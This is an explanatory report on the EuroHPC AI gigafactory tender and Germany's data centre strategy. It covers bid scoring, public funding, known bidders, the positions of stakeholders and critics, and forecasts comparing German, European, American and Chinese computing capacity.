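At €2 an hour, for example, €200 million buys 100 million hours. That equals about 2,300 H100s running continuously for five years, or 9% of the 25,000 in a Lot 1 site. If all the money from both phases were spread over five years, it would buy 15% of the capacity in Lot 1 and 23% in Lot 2 at this price. Public money can equal up to about a third of the equipment cost and still buy much less than a third of the capacity, because the price of an hour must also cover electricity, staff, buildings and profit. At most plausible prices, a gigafactory therefore has to sell the large majority of its capacity to other customers.

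The public buyers are not paying for bare chips alone. EuroHPC distinguishes three layers of service:

- **Layer 1** gives experts direct access to chips and storage, with software that distributes their jobs.
- **Layer 2** adds ready-made environments in which developers can train and adapt models.
- **Layer 3** offers finished AI models and services such as translation or document analysis, mainly for public authorities and small firms without AI specialists.

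In the first order, half of the computing time in Lot 1 and 40% in Lot 2 is for layer 3. A large part of the public capacity would therefore be used to run existing models, although politicians often justify gigafactories by the need to train new models. EuroHPC can shift the mix by up to 10% in the first order and change it further in later orders.

The public buyers can decide who uses their computing time. According to EuroHPC's June presentation, they can also resell it. A government that has bought more than its universities and authorities need could therefore sell the rest to companies.

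### How EuroHPC scores the bids

EuroHPC first checks the quality of each bid. Five to seven independent technical experts assess the site, the technology and the benefits for Europe, and three to six financial experts examine the business plan. Bidders must show that they control the land, how far their planning and environmental approvals have progressed, and what the grid operator has agreed to supply. A bid needs at least 60 of 100 points for overall quality and a minimum score in each category.

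For the bids that pass, quality counts for half of the final score, and price for a quarter. The last quarter depends on the size of the site and the services that it offers to public users. Written out in full, the weights are:

| What EuroHPC assesses | Share of the final score |
|---|---|
| Price per unit of computing work | 25% |
| Technical quality | 20% |
| Financing and business plan | 20% |
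| Computing capacity | 12.5% |
| Services for public users | 12.5% |
| Benefits for Europe | 10% |

To compare prices, EuroHPC divides the hourly price of each chip by its score in H100-equivalents. The cheapest bid receives 100 points for price, and a bid that costs twice as much receives 50.

Points for size begin at the minimum and rise evenly up to a ceiling. In Lot 1, the ceiling is 50,000 H100-equivalents in phase 1 and 100,000 in phase 2. In Lot 2, it is 70,000 and 200,000. Larger sites are allowed but earn no extra points or EU money.

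In an invented example from Lot 1, bidder A offers a better and larger site and bidder B a lower price.

| | Bidder A | Bidder B |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 80 points | 72 points |
| H100-equivalents in phase 1 and phase 2 | 40,000 and 90,000 | 25,000 and 75,000 |
| Points for size (maximum 50) | 34 | 10 |
| Points for services (maximum 50) | 40 | 35 |
| Price per H100-equivalent and hour | €2.00 | €1.60 |
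| Points for price | 80 | 100 |
| **Final score** | **78.5** | **72.25** |

A's final score is half of 80, plus a quarter of 74 (the points for size and services), plus a quarter of 80. A wins although its price is 25% higher. These rules give a consortium good reason to promise a large expansion, because the experts award points for phase 2 now, before anyone knows whether the EU will have the money for it.

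Bidders have to name prices only for the phase 1 chips. EuroHPC will later adjust these prices with a formula that keeps a fifth of the original price fixed and ties the rest to inflation and to what cloud providers charge for AI computing. If general prices rise by 5% and cloud prices fall by 30%, the public buyers pay about 21% less for the same computing work. EuroHPC also wants the phase 2 price to be no higher than the original price. The operator therefore bears most of the risk of falling computing prices, while its debts stay the same.

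EuroHPC's executive director receives the results and may suggest changes to the ranking before the Governing Board makes the final choice. Good bids that do not win go on a reserve list for 12 months, which the board can extend by up to 12 more. If the EU finds more money, EuroHPC can offer these bidders contracts without a new tender.

### Missing national budgets and unnamed bidders

Economía Digital reported that EuroHPC had not received any bids when it first moved the deadline in October, although more than 70 groups had come forward in the informal call of 2025, when they did not have to commit any money. The absence of bids may not show a lack of interest, because the original deadline was still three weeks away and companies often submit such large bids at the last moment.

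On 5 November, EuroHPC JU extended the deadline for Lot 1 to 4 February 2027 because some governments had not finished their budget procedures and could not yet promise their share. Since a bid without a national promise is invalid, consortia in those countries could not have taken part. The deadline for Lot 2 stayed at 3 December. For technical reasons, EuroHPC also discarded every draft and bid already in its system, so bidders in both lots had to enter theirs again.

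The two lots are now on different timetables. In June, EuroHPC planned about seven weeks for checking, assessing and ranking the bids. At that pace, it would choose the winners of Lot 2 in the second half of January 2027 and those of Lot 1 in late March. The sites would have to open within 18 months of the contracts being signed, which puts the deadline in the second half of 2028. Phase 2 cannot begin before the EU's next budget starts in 2028, so full-sized gigafactories are unlikely before 2029.

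EuroHPC treats the bids as confidential and does not announce any results until it has informed the bidders. The names known so far come from companies and governments that have announced their plans:

- **Nordic and Baltic countries:** Nokia, the telecoms company Telia, the cloud providers Verda and Nscale, and the energy storage company Skeleton announced a joint bid in November, according to Stan.
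- **Portugal:** The government planned a bid for a site in the port town of Sines, with the state development bank in charge. It set aside up to €200 million for computing time, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). This is the amount that a host country has to contribute to a Lot 2 site in phase 1.
- **Germany:** The cloud provider Polarise (2026), based in Düsseldorf, announced in August that it intended to bid as part of a consortium. It is one of several German companies with an interest in the tender.

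None of these announcements proves that a bid reached EuroHPC by 3 December. A consortium that missed the deadline for a large site could still bid for a medium-sized one, if its host country supports Lot 1. The rules allow a company to lead one bid in each lot.

### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The EU also wants to make it easier to build data centres that receive no public money. This is the purpose of the Cloud and AI Development Act, which the European Commission announced in April 2025 as part of its plan for AI. The goal is to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform.

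In its 2025 plan, the Commission gave the act two main tasks, to speed up permits for data centres that use energy and water efficiently and to secure enough cloud capacity under European control for especially sensitive uses. Such a law needs approval from both the European Parliament and the Council before it can change any permit procedure. The gigafactory tender does not depend on the act, because its legal basis is Regulation 2026/150.

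Tripling capacity in five to seven years requires growth of 17% to 25% a year, compared with about 15% for Germany's target. At that rate, Germany's capacity would grow to about 2.6 times its present size in seven years. If Germany, Europe's largest market, only just meets its target, the other member states will have to more than triple their capacity.

The gigafactories can contribute only a small part of this growth. At the minimum size for phase 2, all seven together would have 930 MW for computing, less than a third of what Germany's data centres have today. Most of the additional capacity would have to come from private data centres that sell no computing time to EuroHPC.

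## What governments, companies and critics want

Most participants in this debate accept that Germany and the EU need more computing capacity, but they disagree about how much, who should take the financial risk and what has to come first. Several of the papers below date from 2025 and were written in response to announcements, before the final German strategy and the tender rules were known.

### The German government and the European Commission

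The German government and the Commission both want companies to build and run the data centres. They differ on what holds the companies back.

The German government mainly wants to improve conditions for data centre operators, who wait a long time for grid connections and permits and pay high electricity prices. It reasons that if it removes these obstacles, private investors will pay for the buildings and chips and bear the loss if they misjudge the market. No ministry then has to guess which chips or customers will matter in 2030. This is why most of the 28 measures concern electricity, land and rules, and why Germany has no grant programme for private data centres. The planned changes to the energy efficiency law follow the same reasoning. Tageblatt reported that the government promised operators relief, while the opposition called the bill a step backwards.

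The Commission believes that very large AI sites need more than good conditions. In a September 2025 speech quoted by Open Future, von der Leyen said that "A European AI is essential for our future independence". European start-ups are supposed to develop, train and run their models in the gigafactories. In its April 2025 plan for AI, quoted in *A Critical Appraisal of the EU AI Compute Strategy* (Hess, 2026), the Commission describes these sites as essential for Europe to compete globally and keep its strategic autonomy in science and critical industries.

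Lenders want signed contracts before they finance a data centre, but a start-up or a hospital can hardly sign a five-year contract for a site that does not exist yet. Data centre operators therefore turn to customers who can. According to a Commission impact assessment cited by Open Future, they often lease new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because these contracts earn back the investment faster.

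Public purchases are meant to give European projects a dependable customer. The tender documents describe the public buyers as a "strategic anchor customer" whose orders give the operator "exceptional revenue predictability". That income should make it easier for a consortium to borrow the rest of the money it needs.

The tender rules also allow foreign companies, including hyperscalers, to be anchor customers, particularly in the first phase. These customers could use the computing capacity while European demand is still growing. A bidder that relies on a few large customers must present a plan, with deadlines, for winning a broader range of European customers. It must also plan to have European-controlled software running by the fourth year.

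Both approaches assume that private investors will respond. Germany needs companies that would build if they got power and permits faster. The Commission needs investors whom a limited public order would persuade to invest, and enough other customers to rent the rest of the site.

### Bitkom, eco and the German Datacenter Association

The industry associations agree with the government's direction but want it to go further and be more specific. On the day the cabinet adopted the strategy, Bitkom's president, Ralf Wintergerst, called it an important signal but no great breakthrough. He supported the targets but criticised the many vague declarations of intent (Bitkom, 2026).

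The associations give electricity, grid connections and rules priority over construction grants. Operators receive a grant once but buy electricity for decades, and a grant doesn't help those who cannot get a grid connection. Béla Waldhauser, the spokesperson of an industry alliance under eco's umbrella, argues in eco's *Data Centre Strategy Remains Too Vague on Electricity Prices and Energy Efficiency* (2026) that international competitiveness depends on the electricity price.

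The German Datacenter Association (GDA), which represents about 260 companies, wants the electricity tax on data centres cut from €20.50 per megawatt-hour to the EU minimum of €0.50. It made the request in *Positionen der GDA für eine nationale Rechenzentrumsstrategie*, written for the government's 2025 consultation. The government was already planning to give parts of manufacturing the minimum rate. A data centre with an average draw of 30 MW uses about 263,000 megawatt-hours a year, so its annual tax bill would fall from about €5.4 million to €130,000. The GDA also wants to keep special grid charges for customers with steady consumption, because data centres can shift little of their consumption to other times of day.

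For grid connections, eco and the GDA want "first ready, first served". Suppose a substation has 150 MW to spare and three companies each want 100 MW. Under first come, first served, the earliest applicant gets its 100 MW even if it has no land. If the grid operator divides the capacity equally, each company gets 50 MW, which may be too little for any of them. The associations would give 100 MW to the company that is ready to build. Under the GDA's proposal, applicants would have to prove that they control the site, have a realistic schedule and can pay. They would also pay a deposit, which the grid operator would later deduct from the connection costs, and could lose their place if they missed binding milestones.

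The GDA was especially worried about competition from battery projects, whose developers had requested more than 100 times the capacity then in operation. In November 2024 the Federal Court of Justice had given large batteries priority by applying a 2007 ordinance designed for power stations to them. The government amended the ordinance in late 2025, after the GDA had written its paper.

The associations want permit deadlines that bind the authorities. The GDA proposes that an application count as complete after a set period, and that a decision on one part of a project bind the officials who examine the next. Standard rules for backup generators would also help, since the GDA reports that their approval often takes more than a year although they run only for tests and in power cuts. It points to the Spanish region of Aragón, where a single authority handles all permits for selected projects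 and has cut the average time from two or three years to about eight months. The GDA also suggests declaring data centres to be in the "overriding public interest". The expansion of fibre and mobile networks already has this legal status, which gives a project extra weight when authorities balance it against other interests.

The dispute over efficiency rules turns on power usage effectiveness (PUE), a site's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use. A PUE of 1.2 means that cooling and other overheads add 20%. The industry would like the law to use the value for which engineers designed the building, not the value measured in operation, because a half-empty data centre looks less efficient than a full one. An invented site needs 1 MW for overheads at all times, plus 0.1 MW for every megawatt its computers draw:

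| | Computers | Overheads | PUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 10 MW | 2 MW | 1.20 |
| 40% full | 4 MW | 1.4 MW | 1.35 |

The building is the same in both cases, but with a limit of 1.2 the operator would break the law until enough customers moved in. A January 2026 government draft contained the change to design values, but the March version promised only "more pragmatic" requirements, which eco criticises as vague. On waste heat, the GDA rejects fixed quotas and wants no penalties where there is no heating network or no buyer. In September, Bitkom again called for workable requirements and rules harmonised across Europe.

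Some of these demands, above all the lower electricity tax, would also cost taxpayers money. But every operator would benefit from the tax cut, and the government would not have to choose among projects. The premise is that capital and customers are already available, but costs and delays in Germany prevent data centres from being built.

### The KIRA report and its three scenarios

A third position is that both programmes are far too small. The KIRA Center, a German AI policy organisation, made the most detailed case for this in an October 2025 report. One of the report's three authors, the economist Monika Schnitzer, chaired the German Council of Economic Experts at the time.

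Fox, Schnitzer and Privitera (2025), in *KI-Rechenzentren in Deutschland*, treat computing capacity as a strategic resource. A country with more of it can train better models and use them in more parts of its economy and administration. A country with too little has to rent from abroad, on terms that others set and can change. Even if companies built everything they had announced by then, Germany would reach at most 225,000 H100-equivalents within two to three years. The authors ask the government to decide how much it wants, and offer three levels for the end of 2028:

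| | Low ambition | Medium ambition | High ambition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power for AI data centres | 0.8 GW | 3.4 GW | 5.9 GW |
| H100-equivalents | 850,000 | 3.4 million | 6 million |
| Of which in one large training site (example) | 250,000 | 500,000 | 3 million |
| Use of AI | Foreign models in key sectors | Foreign models throughout the economy and administration | Also Germany's own frontier models |
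| Public funding for AI | Low tens of billions of euros | Mid tens of billions | Low hundreds of billions |
| Permits | A working group of the federal government and states | 12 to 18 months | At most 6 months |

With low ambition, Germany would cover a fifth of its own demand. It could run AI domestically where security or fast responses matter most, and train specialised models for its industries. For the rest, it would depend on foreign cloud providers having spare capacity and on their governments letting them share it.

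The medium level covers four fifths of demand. At that level, companies and public authorities could use AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, in every field without relying much on foreign data centres. But the best models would still come from abroad.

Only the high level includes frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Germany could develop them according to its own safety standards and values, and no foreign company or government could directly cut off access. Fox and colleagues think several countries could share this effort, but a European project would have to go well beyond the five gigafactories the EU was then planning.

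#### How the authors calculated the scenarios

The low and medium scenarios share one estimate of demand, which starts from Deloitte's broad count of 1.6 GW for 2025 and grows by 27% a year, reaching 4.2 GW at the end of 2028. The growth rate comes from a model that the consultancy McKinsey built for the British government. Deloitte's own forecast for Germany has a similar rate of 24.5%. The low scenario is 20% of the 4.2 GW and the medium one is 80%. These percentages are illustrative choices that represent different levels of ambition.

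At 27% a year, demand takes four years to grow from 1.6 to 4.2 GW, so the 1.6 GW figure has to be for the beginning of 2025. If it is for the end of that year, demand reaches only about 3.3 GW, and the two scenarios shrink to about 0.7 and 2.6 GW.

For the high scenario, the authors estimate how much computation a frontier model will need at the end of 2028. They assume that the amount keeps growing by a factor of 3.5 to 4 a year, which leads to between 1.5 × 10²⁸ and 2.3 × 10²⁸ operations for one training run. The number of chips then follows from

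chips = operations ÷ (speed of one chip × share of that speed reached in practice × training time)

The estimate is based on an H100 reaching 40% of its advertised 989 trillion operations per second and training lasting 258 days, or about 22 million seconds. One chip then completes about 8.8 × 10²¹ operations, so the training run needs 1.7 to 2.6 million H100-equivalents.

Germany would also need chips to run the models. The number is hard to predict, so the estimate covers three scenarios, in which inference makes up 15%, 25% or 50% of all computation. It also assumes that chips reach only 15% of their maximum speed during inference. The total ranges from 2.5 to 9.5 million H100-equivalents, or 2.5 to 9.3 GW. The table gives the midpoints of these ranges, 6 million and 5.9 GW.

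The high scenario is supposed to include everything in the medium one, but this calculation does not build on the medium scenario. At the lower end of its range, the high scenario would need less power than the medium one, even though it is the most ambitious strategy.

The report also measures power differently from the German government and computing capacity differently from EuroHPC. Its power figures include 10% for cooling and other overheads, which the government leaves out. Without them, the scenarios come to about 0.8, 3.1 and 5.4 GW. The government's AI target of about 2 GW for 2030 therefore lies between the low and medium scenarios, which are for 2028. KIRA counts an Nvidia B200 as 2.27 H100s, while EuroHPC counts it as 3.20. At EuroHPC's rate, the low scenario's 850,000 H100-equivalents would be about 1.2 million.

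#### Why build so much under uncertainty

Fox and colleagues accept that AI progress could slow down, but still consider the high level of ambition the more robust choice. If AI changes the world about as much as the internet did, they argue, Germany might spend more than necessary but would still be a leading AI country. If the change is closer to an industrial revolution within a few years, a country that built too little could fall behind permanently. They see little risk of overcapacity even if Germany builds much faster.

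At every level of ambition, they want at least 200,000 H100-equivalents by 2028 in data centres in Germany or elsewhere in the EU, run by German or other European operators. They accept American chips because they see no prospect of competitive chips made entirely in Europe in the next few years.

To build faster, they propose special zones in which one authority approves data centres and their power supply. A project would count as approved unless the authority gave reasons against it within a fixed period, such as three to six months. Operators could also build their own power stations on site. The chancellery would coordinate the ministries, as it did in 2022 when Germany built import terminals for liquefied gas within months. They would welcome a German gigafactory as a first step.

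All this assumes that computing capacity leads to economic strength. The paper itself says that without enough investors, skilled people and companies that use AI, Germany could end up with expensive, underused data centres.

### Interface and Open Future

*Built for Purpose?* (Hess and Sieker, 2025), a paper by the think tank Interface and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, argues that the Commission blames Europe's weakness in AI mainly on a lack of chips and gives too little thought to who would use them. An operator has to pay for its chips whether or not anyone rents them. Commercial providers therefore do all they can to avoid idle capacity, and the paper identifies two methods they use.

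One model is to build for an anchor customer. OpenAI, for example, uses entire sites that Microsoft or Oracle provides. This model suits the gigafactories' original purpose of training and running frontier models. But only the leading AI developers need so much capacity, and in October 2025 Hess and Sieker counted only one in Europe, the French company Mistral. Mistral was already planning a large site in France with another provider.

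The other way is to rent chips to many smaller customers. Neoclouds, cloud companies that specialise in AI chips, do much of their business this way. The paper calls this model more realistic for Europe, but replacing a single AI developer that rents 70,000 chips would take 350 companies renting 200 each.

A gigafactory of this kind would no longer exist mainly to train frontier models. It would compete with neoclouds, which are often cheaper and some of which are European. Hess and Sieker therefore want it to supplement computing time with services such as ready-made software, continuing support and help for companies that are new to AI. They suggest it could also reserve capacity for European AI models that serve the public, or specialise in industries with steady demand, such as cars in Germany, or health and media in Spain.

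From this they derive three tests for every bid:

- **Demand:** The bidder estimates how much computing its customers will need and proves it with commitments, such as letters of intent.
- **Goal:** The purpose of the site fits the AI industry that Europe actually has.
- **Advantage:** Customers have a reason to choose the gigafactory over a hyperscaler or neocloud.

The tender meets part of the first test, since EuroHPC now asks bidders for letters of intent, memoranda of understanding or advance contracts.

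In March 2026, four months before the tender opened, Hess argued that there was still no clear, agreed purpose for the gigafactories. In its April 2025 plan, the Commission described them as sites for developing and training models with hundreds of trillions of parameters. The call for interest added running models for users, and the January 2026 regulation covers everything from development to large-scale inference. Hess also asks how much demand would come from ministries and critical sectors, and why a customer should choose a gigafactory over a European neocloud.

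In an earlier article, *Eine Gigafactory reicht vorerst*, Hess (2025) proposed building one pilot site and examining its effects before expanding. She said this would save billions.

Open Future, which campaigns for digital technology in the public interest, has itself called for using public purchasing to steer private investment. But it worries that if hyperscalers become the gigafactories' anchor customers, they may run their services outside the sovereignty conditions that otherwise apply to the site. The EU would then be helping to finance capacity for the companies whose dominance it wants to reduce.

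Open Future's more basic objection is to the size of the sites. It argues that by paying for very large sites before European demand exists, the EU assumes that European AI will need them, and makes developers more likely to choose methods that need them. The organisation wants Europe to decide what it wants from AI before choosing which technology and infrastructure to support with public money.

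Neither organisation sees a chip shortage as the tightest constraint. Their approach also assumes that Europe can build in steps, or build differently, without falling too far behind while it waits for demand to appear.

### Environmental and digital-rights groups

Not all of these critics reject the expansion. *Standpunkt für die Planung, den Bau und den Betrieb von Rechenzentren* (2026), a position paper by BUND Sachsen, the Saxon branch of a large environmental association, accepts that society needs big data centres and that Europe should depend less on infrastructure from outside the EU. Greenpeace goes further and wants new computing capacity to be bound by planetary boundaries, the limits within which the Earth's natural systems stay stable. The critics agree that operators should have to meet strict conditions before they build, because it is difficult to change the location, cooling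 and heat connections of a finished data centre.

Critics argue first that clean electricity is scarce. In *Wie die Bundesregierung die Regulierung von Rechenzentren aushöhlt*, Leonard Burtscher cites a forecast that German data centres will use about 80 terawatt-hours a year by 2045, enough to power 40 million electric cars or heat pumps in 16 million households. Grid capacity is also limited. Social Europe's *Europe’s AI revolution runs on public infrastructure* describes the gigafactory plan as a massive new claim on public infrastructure, since companies can build data centres much faster than grid operators can build the lines to supply them.

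Most of these groups want data centres to run on renewable power, but they define that differently. Umweltinstitut München, an environmental organisation, proposed at least 80% renewable power for new sites from 2026. AlgorithmWatch, which studies the social effects of automated systems, asks for electricity from additional plants that feed into the German grid (Bothe 2026, *Stellungnahme anlässlich der geplanten Novelle des Energieeffizienzgesetzes*). Otherwise a data centre could buy up existing green power and leave more coal and gas for everyone else.

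The research institute Öko-Institut wants operators to match their consumption with renewable generation at least hour by hour. Take a data centre that draws 10 MW around the clock, or 240 megawatt-hours a day, and buys the output of a solar park that produces 30 MW for eight hours:

| Method | Renewable power that counts | Share of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Daily total | 240 MWh | 100% |
| Hour by hour | 80 MWh | 33% |

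Under the first method, the operator can claim to run entirely on solar power even though the data centre draws on other sources for 16 hours a day. Operators can also use an annual balance, which is even less strict.

The critics also defend the existing energy efficiency law. It requires new data centres to have a PUE of at most 1.2 from July 2026, and to pass on a rising share of their waste heat, up to 20% from July 2028. In *Studie*, a press release on research by the Fraunhofer institute ISI, Umweltinstitut München calls the planned changes irresponsible and bad for Germany as a business location. Bothe wants operators to keep publishing energy figures for each site, even though the bill adds an exception for trade secrets. Without them, neither neighbours nor towns that plan heating networks can check how much energy a data centre uses.

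The Green group in the Bundestag takes a similar position but puts more weight on speed. Its paper *Souverän gegen Big Tech* (2026) proposes that planners give preference to the most sustainable projects, which would save their operators time. These projects would use additional renewable power, pass on their heat, need little water and avoid harmful coolants.

Digital-rights groups also ask who benefits. Bündnis F5 is an alliance that includes AlgorithmWatch, Reporters Without Borders and Wikimedia Deutschland. Its *Stellungnahme zur Entwicklung der nationalen Rechenzentrumsstrategie* calls Germany's dependence on a few technology companies a growing problem. LobbyControl, which monitors lobbying, compared a leaked late-2025 draft of the efficiency bill with papers by large technology companies and their associations. It concluded that the economics ministry had largely adopted the demands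 of operators such as Microsoft and Google.

The critics make these demands because they think operators will not save enough power and water unless the law makes them. They must also assume either that companies will still build in Germany under strict rules, or that a smaller expansion is acceptable.

### Five disputes

The table shows where each group stands on the main points of disagreement. A dash means that the group has no clear common position.

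| | German government and Commission | Industry associations | KIRA | Interface and Open Future | Environmental and digital-rights groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Size of the gap** | Large, but Europe can catch up | Large, and expected growth is too slow | Far larger than current plans | Demand matters more than the number of chips | Environmental limits should decide how much to build |
| **Paying users** | Public orders will help attract others | – | Little risk of overcapacity | Bidders should prove demand first | – |
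| **National against EU interests** | Germany wants a site of its own; the EU chooses among all member states | German rules should not be stricter than the EU's | Build mostly at home, share frontier projects | Connect national and EU plans | – |
| **Foreign dependence** | European-led operators, with foreign customers allowed | More data centres in Germany strengthen sovereignty | European operators, with US chips for now | Hyperscalers could take up much of the capacity | A few technology companies have too much power |
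| **Power and environment** | Faster connections, looser efficiency rules | Cheaper power, simpler rules | Power for AI as a national priority | Hess: test the effects of one site first | Binding conditions before expansion |

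## How far behind Germany and the EU are, and what the targets would change

Germany's data centres have an IT connection capacity of about 3.3 GW in 2026. AI and high-performance computing account for about 670 MW of it, up from about 500 MW in 2025. Frischholz's *Rechenzentren* takes these figures from the study Bitkom published in November 2026. The United States had about 48 GW in 2024 and China 38 GW.

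| IT connection capacity | 2024 | 2030 (forecast of 2024) | 2035 (forecast of 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 48 GW | 95 GW | 160 GW |
| China | 38 GW | 64 GW | 90 GW |
| Europe | 16 GW | 28 GW | 37 GW |
| Germany | 2.7 GW | 4.8 GW | 9.7 GW |

The first two columns come from Bitkom's *Rechenzentren* (2024) and, for Europe, from a presentation by Bitkom's data centre specialist, Wagner (2026), in *Rechenzentren als Schlüsselinfrastruktur*. In 2024 the United States had almost 18 times as much capacity as Germany and three times as much as Europe. If Bitkom's new forecast is right, the United States will have 16 times as much as Germany in 2035 and more than four times as much as Europe. Germany would roughly keep pace while the rest of the continent fell further behind, but the gap between the United States and Germany would still grow from 45 GW to 150 GW.

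These figures are for Europe, not just the EU, so they include the United Kingdom, which will have Europe's second-largest capacity in 2035, after Germany, according to BRF's *USA und China bauen viel mehr Rechenzentren als Europa*. Bitkom expects Europe's capacity in 2035 to be only 2.3 times its 2024 level, whereas the Commission aims to triple the EU's capacity within five to seven years.

All such comparisons are rough. EcoAustria, an Austrian economic research institute, points out that directly comparable national figures do not exist. McKinsey puts global demand at 55 GW in 2023, in a chart that Wagner reproduces, but the three regions in the table add up to 102 GW in 2024. One year's growth cannot explain that difference, so the analysts must be counting different things. It is therefore safer to use ratios from a single source than to compare gigawatt figures from several.

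### Where the gap is widest

Germany's share of the world total depends on what one counts:

| | Germany's share of the world |
|---|---|
| Economic output (2025) | 4.2% |
| Electricity used by data centres (2024) | about 4% |
| Installed servers (2024) | 2.5% |
| AI computing capacity (2025) | less than 2% |

Germany's share of the world's data centre electricity use, about 4%, is an estimate. German data centres used about 20 terawatt-hours in 2024. The German government cites an International Energy Agency forecast that worldwide consumption will double to about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, which implies a current total of about 470. The German figure includes small server rooms, so 4% may be too high. Germany had 3.5% of the world's servers in 2015.

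Fox and colleagues take their AI figures from the research institute Epoch AI, whose data cover 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance. Germany's real share of the world total could be well below 2%, because the data probably cover public machines like JUPITER more fully than American companies' private clusters.

Chip counts for single systems show the same imbalance. In late 2025 the largest known commercial AI site in Germany, run by Aleph Alpha, had 512 AI chips, according to Bitkom's *Rechenzentren in Deutschland* (2025). JUPITER had about 24,000, and Deutsche Telekom and Nvidia were planning a site with 10,000 for 2026. OpenAI wanted to have a million chips by the end of 2025 and Meta 1.3 million, although both companies spread theirs over many sites. The German figures are also incomplete, because Bitkom has no data on how many AI chips the hyperscalers run in their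 German data centres.

Fox and colleagues expect the world to have roughly 220 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2028, judging by the percentages they give for their scenarios. The German projects they knew of in September 2025 would bring the country to at most 225,000, or 0.1% of that total. They sort countries into four groups by existing and planned capacity. Germany is in the second-lowest group, with Brazil, Canada and Vietnam, while France and the United Kingdom move up to the second-highest. A gigafactory might be just enough to move Germany into that group too.

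Investment in German data centres is growing quickly. The €23.5 billion for 2026 is 57% more than the roughly €15 billion invested in 2025. According to Bitkom, about €3.3 billion of the 2025 total went into buildings and their technical equipment, and €12 billion into servers and other hardware. Some of the hardware replaces old machines, so not all of the money adds capacity.

American companies spend on a much larger scale. Meta alone planned to spend $60 billion to $65 billion on AI in 2025, according to an article that Bitkom cites. That is more than three times what all data centre operators together invested in Germany that year. The EU's gigafactory programme totals about €30 billion of public and private money over several years, which equals about 15 months of German data centre investment at the 2026 rate.

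### The targets and the growth that analysts already expected

Until 2025, Germany's capacity grew more slowly than the two targets require:

| Growth per year | All data centres | AI and high-performance computing |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 to 2025 | 6% | 12% |
| 2025 to 2026 | 11% | 26% to 50% |
| Needed from 2025 to 2030 | 15% | 32% |
| Still needed from 2026 to 2030 | 16% | 31% |

The wide range for AI in 2026 comes from an inconsistency in Borderstep's figures. Borderstep puts the AI share for 2025 at 15%, or 447 MW, but Wagner shows a chart from the same study with 530 MW. Either way, AI capacity is growing at about the speed the government wants, but total capacity is growing too slowly. Operators added 320 MW in 2026 and would have to add an average of 665 MW in each of the next four years to meet the government's target.

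The strategy is ambitious only if its targets differ from the growth that would probably have happened anyway. Borderstep made a forecast for 2030 in late 2025, a few months before the cabinet adopted the strategy, and Bitkom issued a new one a year later.

| | Borderstep's forecast for 2030 (2025) | Bitkom's forecast for 2030 (2026) | Government target |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data centres | 5,040 MW | about 5,800 MW | about 5,960 MW |
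| AI and high-performance computing | 2,020 MW | more than 2,100 MW | about 2,000 MW |
| Everything else | 3,020 MW | about 3,700 MW | about 3,960 MW |

The AI target is practically the same as the forecast made before the strategy existed. Analysts already expected Germany to reach about 2 GW in 2030 without any of the 28 measures. If the starting point is 530 MW, the target is 2,120 MW, still only slightly more than the forecast.

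The overall target is more demanding, exceeding the old forecast by about 900 MW. Nearly all of the excess is in ordinary data centres, which is odd for a strategy that presents AI as the main reason to build. However, the government set both targets as minimums. If the additional 900 MW all went to AI, Germany would have about 2.9 GW of AI capacity.

By November 2026 most of that excess had disappeared. Frischholz reports that AI will take up more than 2,100 MW in 2030, or 36% of the total, which implies a total of about 5.8 GW. The same article gives a total of 5 GW for 2030, but 2,100 MW would be 42% of that. If the higher figure is right, Bitkom now expects Germany to come within about 3% of the overall target. The new forecast may already include some effect of the strategy, but rising demand for AI is the likelier reason for the change, because the forecast appeared only eight months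 after the cabinet's decision, when few of the measures had taken effect.

A forecast of this kind depends on a few very large projects. According to Bitkom, companies had publicly announced almost 5,500 MW of new capacity in Germany by late 2025. Borderstep forecast growth by 2030 equal to about 37% of that, while the government's target requires 54%. Two projects, 480 MW in Nierstein near Mainz and about 1,000 MW under discussion in Dummerstorf near Rostock, would provide half of the growth that the target requires. The Dummerstorf project alone is larger than the 900 MW gap between the target and Borderstep's forecast.

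Small installations of less than 100 kilowatts, such as the server room of a medium-sized company, make up 27% of Germany's capacity, or about 800 MW, and that share of the capacity hardly grows in absolute terms. If it stays at about 800 MW, the larger data centres must grow to 2.4 times their 2025 capacity for the total to double.

Whether Germany would gain on other countries by meeting the overall target depends on how fast they build. In 2024, Bitkom forecast 95 GW for the United States. Germany's 5.96 GW would be one sixteenth of that, the same ratio as German capacity in 2025 to American capacity in 2024. But McKinsey expects worldwide demand to grow by 19% to 27% a year until 2030. If supply keeps up with McKinsey's middle figure of 22%, world capacity will grow to 2.7 times its size in five years, and Germany's share will shrink by a quarter even if it doubles its capacity.

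Recent growth supports the less favourable view. Bitkom, citing the property consultancy CBRE, reports that in the year to early 2025 capacity rose by 43% in the four big American markets and by 7% in Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam and Paris together. Frankfurt grew fastest of the four European cities, at 14%, which is close to the rate that Germany as a whole now needs.

### What counts as AI capacity

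AI accounts for about a sixth of Germany's data centre capacity by Borderstep's narrow count (0.5 GW), and more than half by Deloitte's broad count (1.6 GW).

Even the smaller number overstates Germany's capacity in modern AI chips. Fox and colleagues list the six most important AI supercomputers in Germany, which together have about 27,000 H100-equivalents. At 1.4 kilowatts each, the rate assumed earlier for an H100 and its share of the server, they would draw less than 40 MW, under a tenth of Borderstep's figure. Smaller company systems, the hyperscalers' chips and conventional supercomputers presumably make up the rest. An operator could therefore help Germany towards its AI target with machines of little use for training a large model.

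Deloitte expects demand for AI capacity in Germany to reach 4.8 GW in 2030. That figure uses the broad count, while the government's 2 GW uses the narrow one, so the 2.8 GW difference does not measure a shortfall. In relative terms, Deloitte expects demand to triple between 2025 and 2030, while the government wants supply to quadruple.

### A gigafactory on the same scale

Comparing a gigafactory with Germany's target requires converting H100-equivalents into gigawatts. In KIRA's low scenario, 850,000 H100-equivalents need 0.8 GW, or 0.94 kilowatts each. A large gigafactory with the minimum of 100,000 would then need about 0.1 GW. If it were in Germany, it would provide 5% of the 2 GW that the government wants for AI. At their combined minimum of 600,000 H100-equivalents after the second phase, all seven gigafactories would need less than 0.6 GW. That is 28% of Germany's target, though the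 gigafactories would be spread across the EU.

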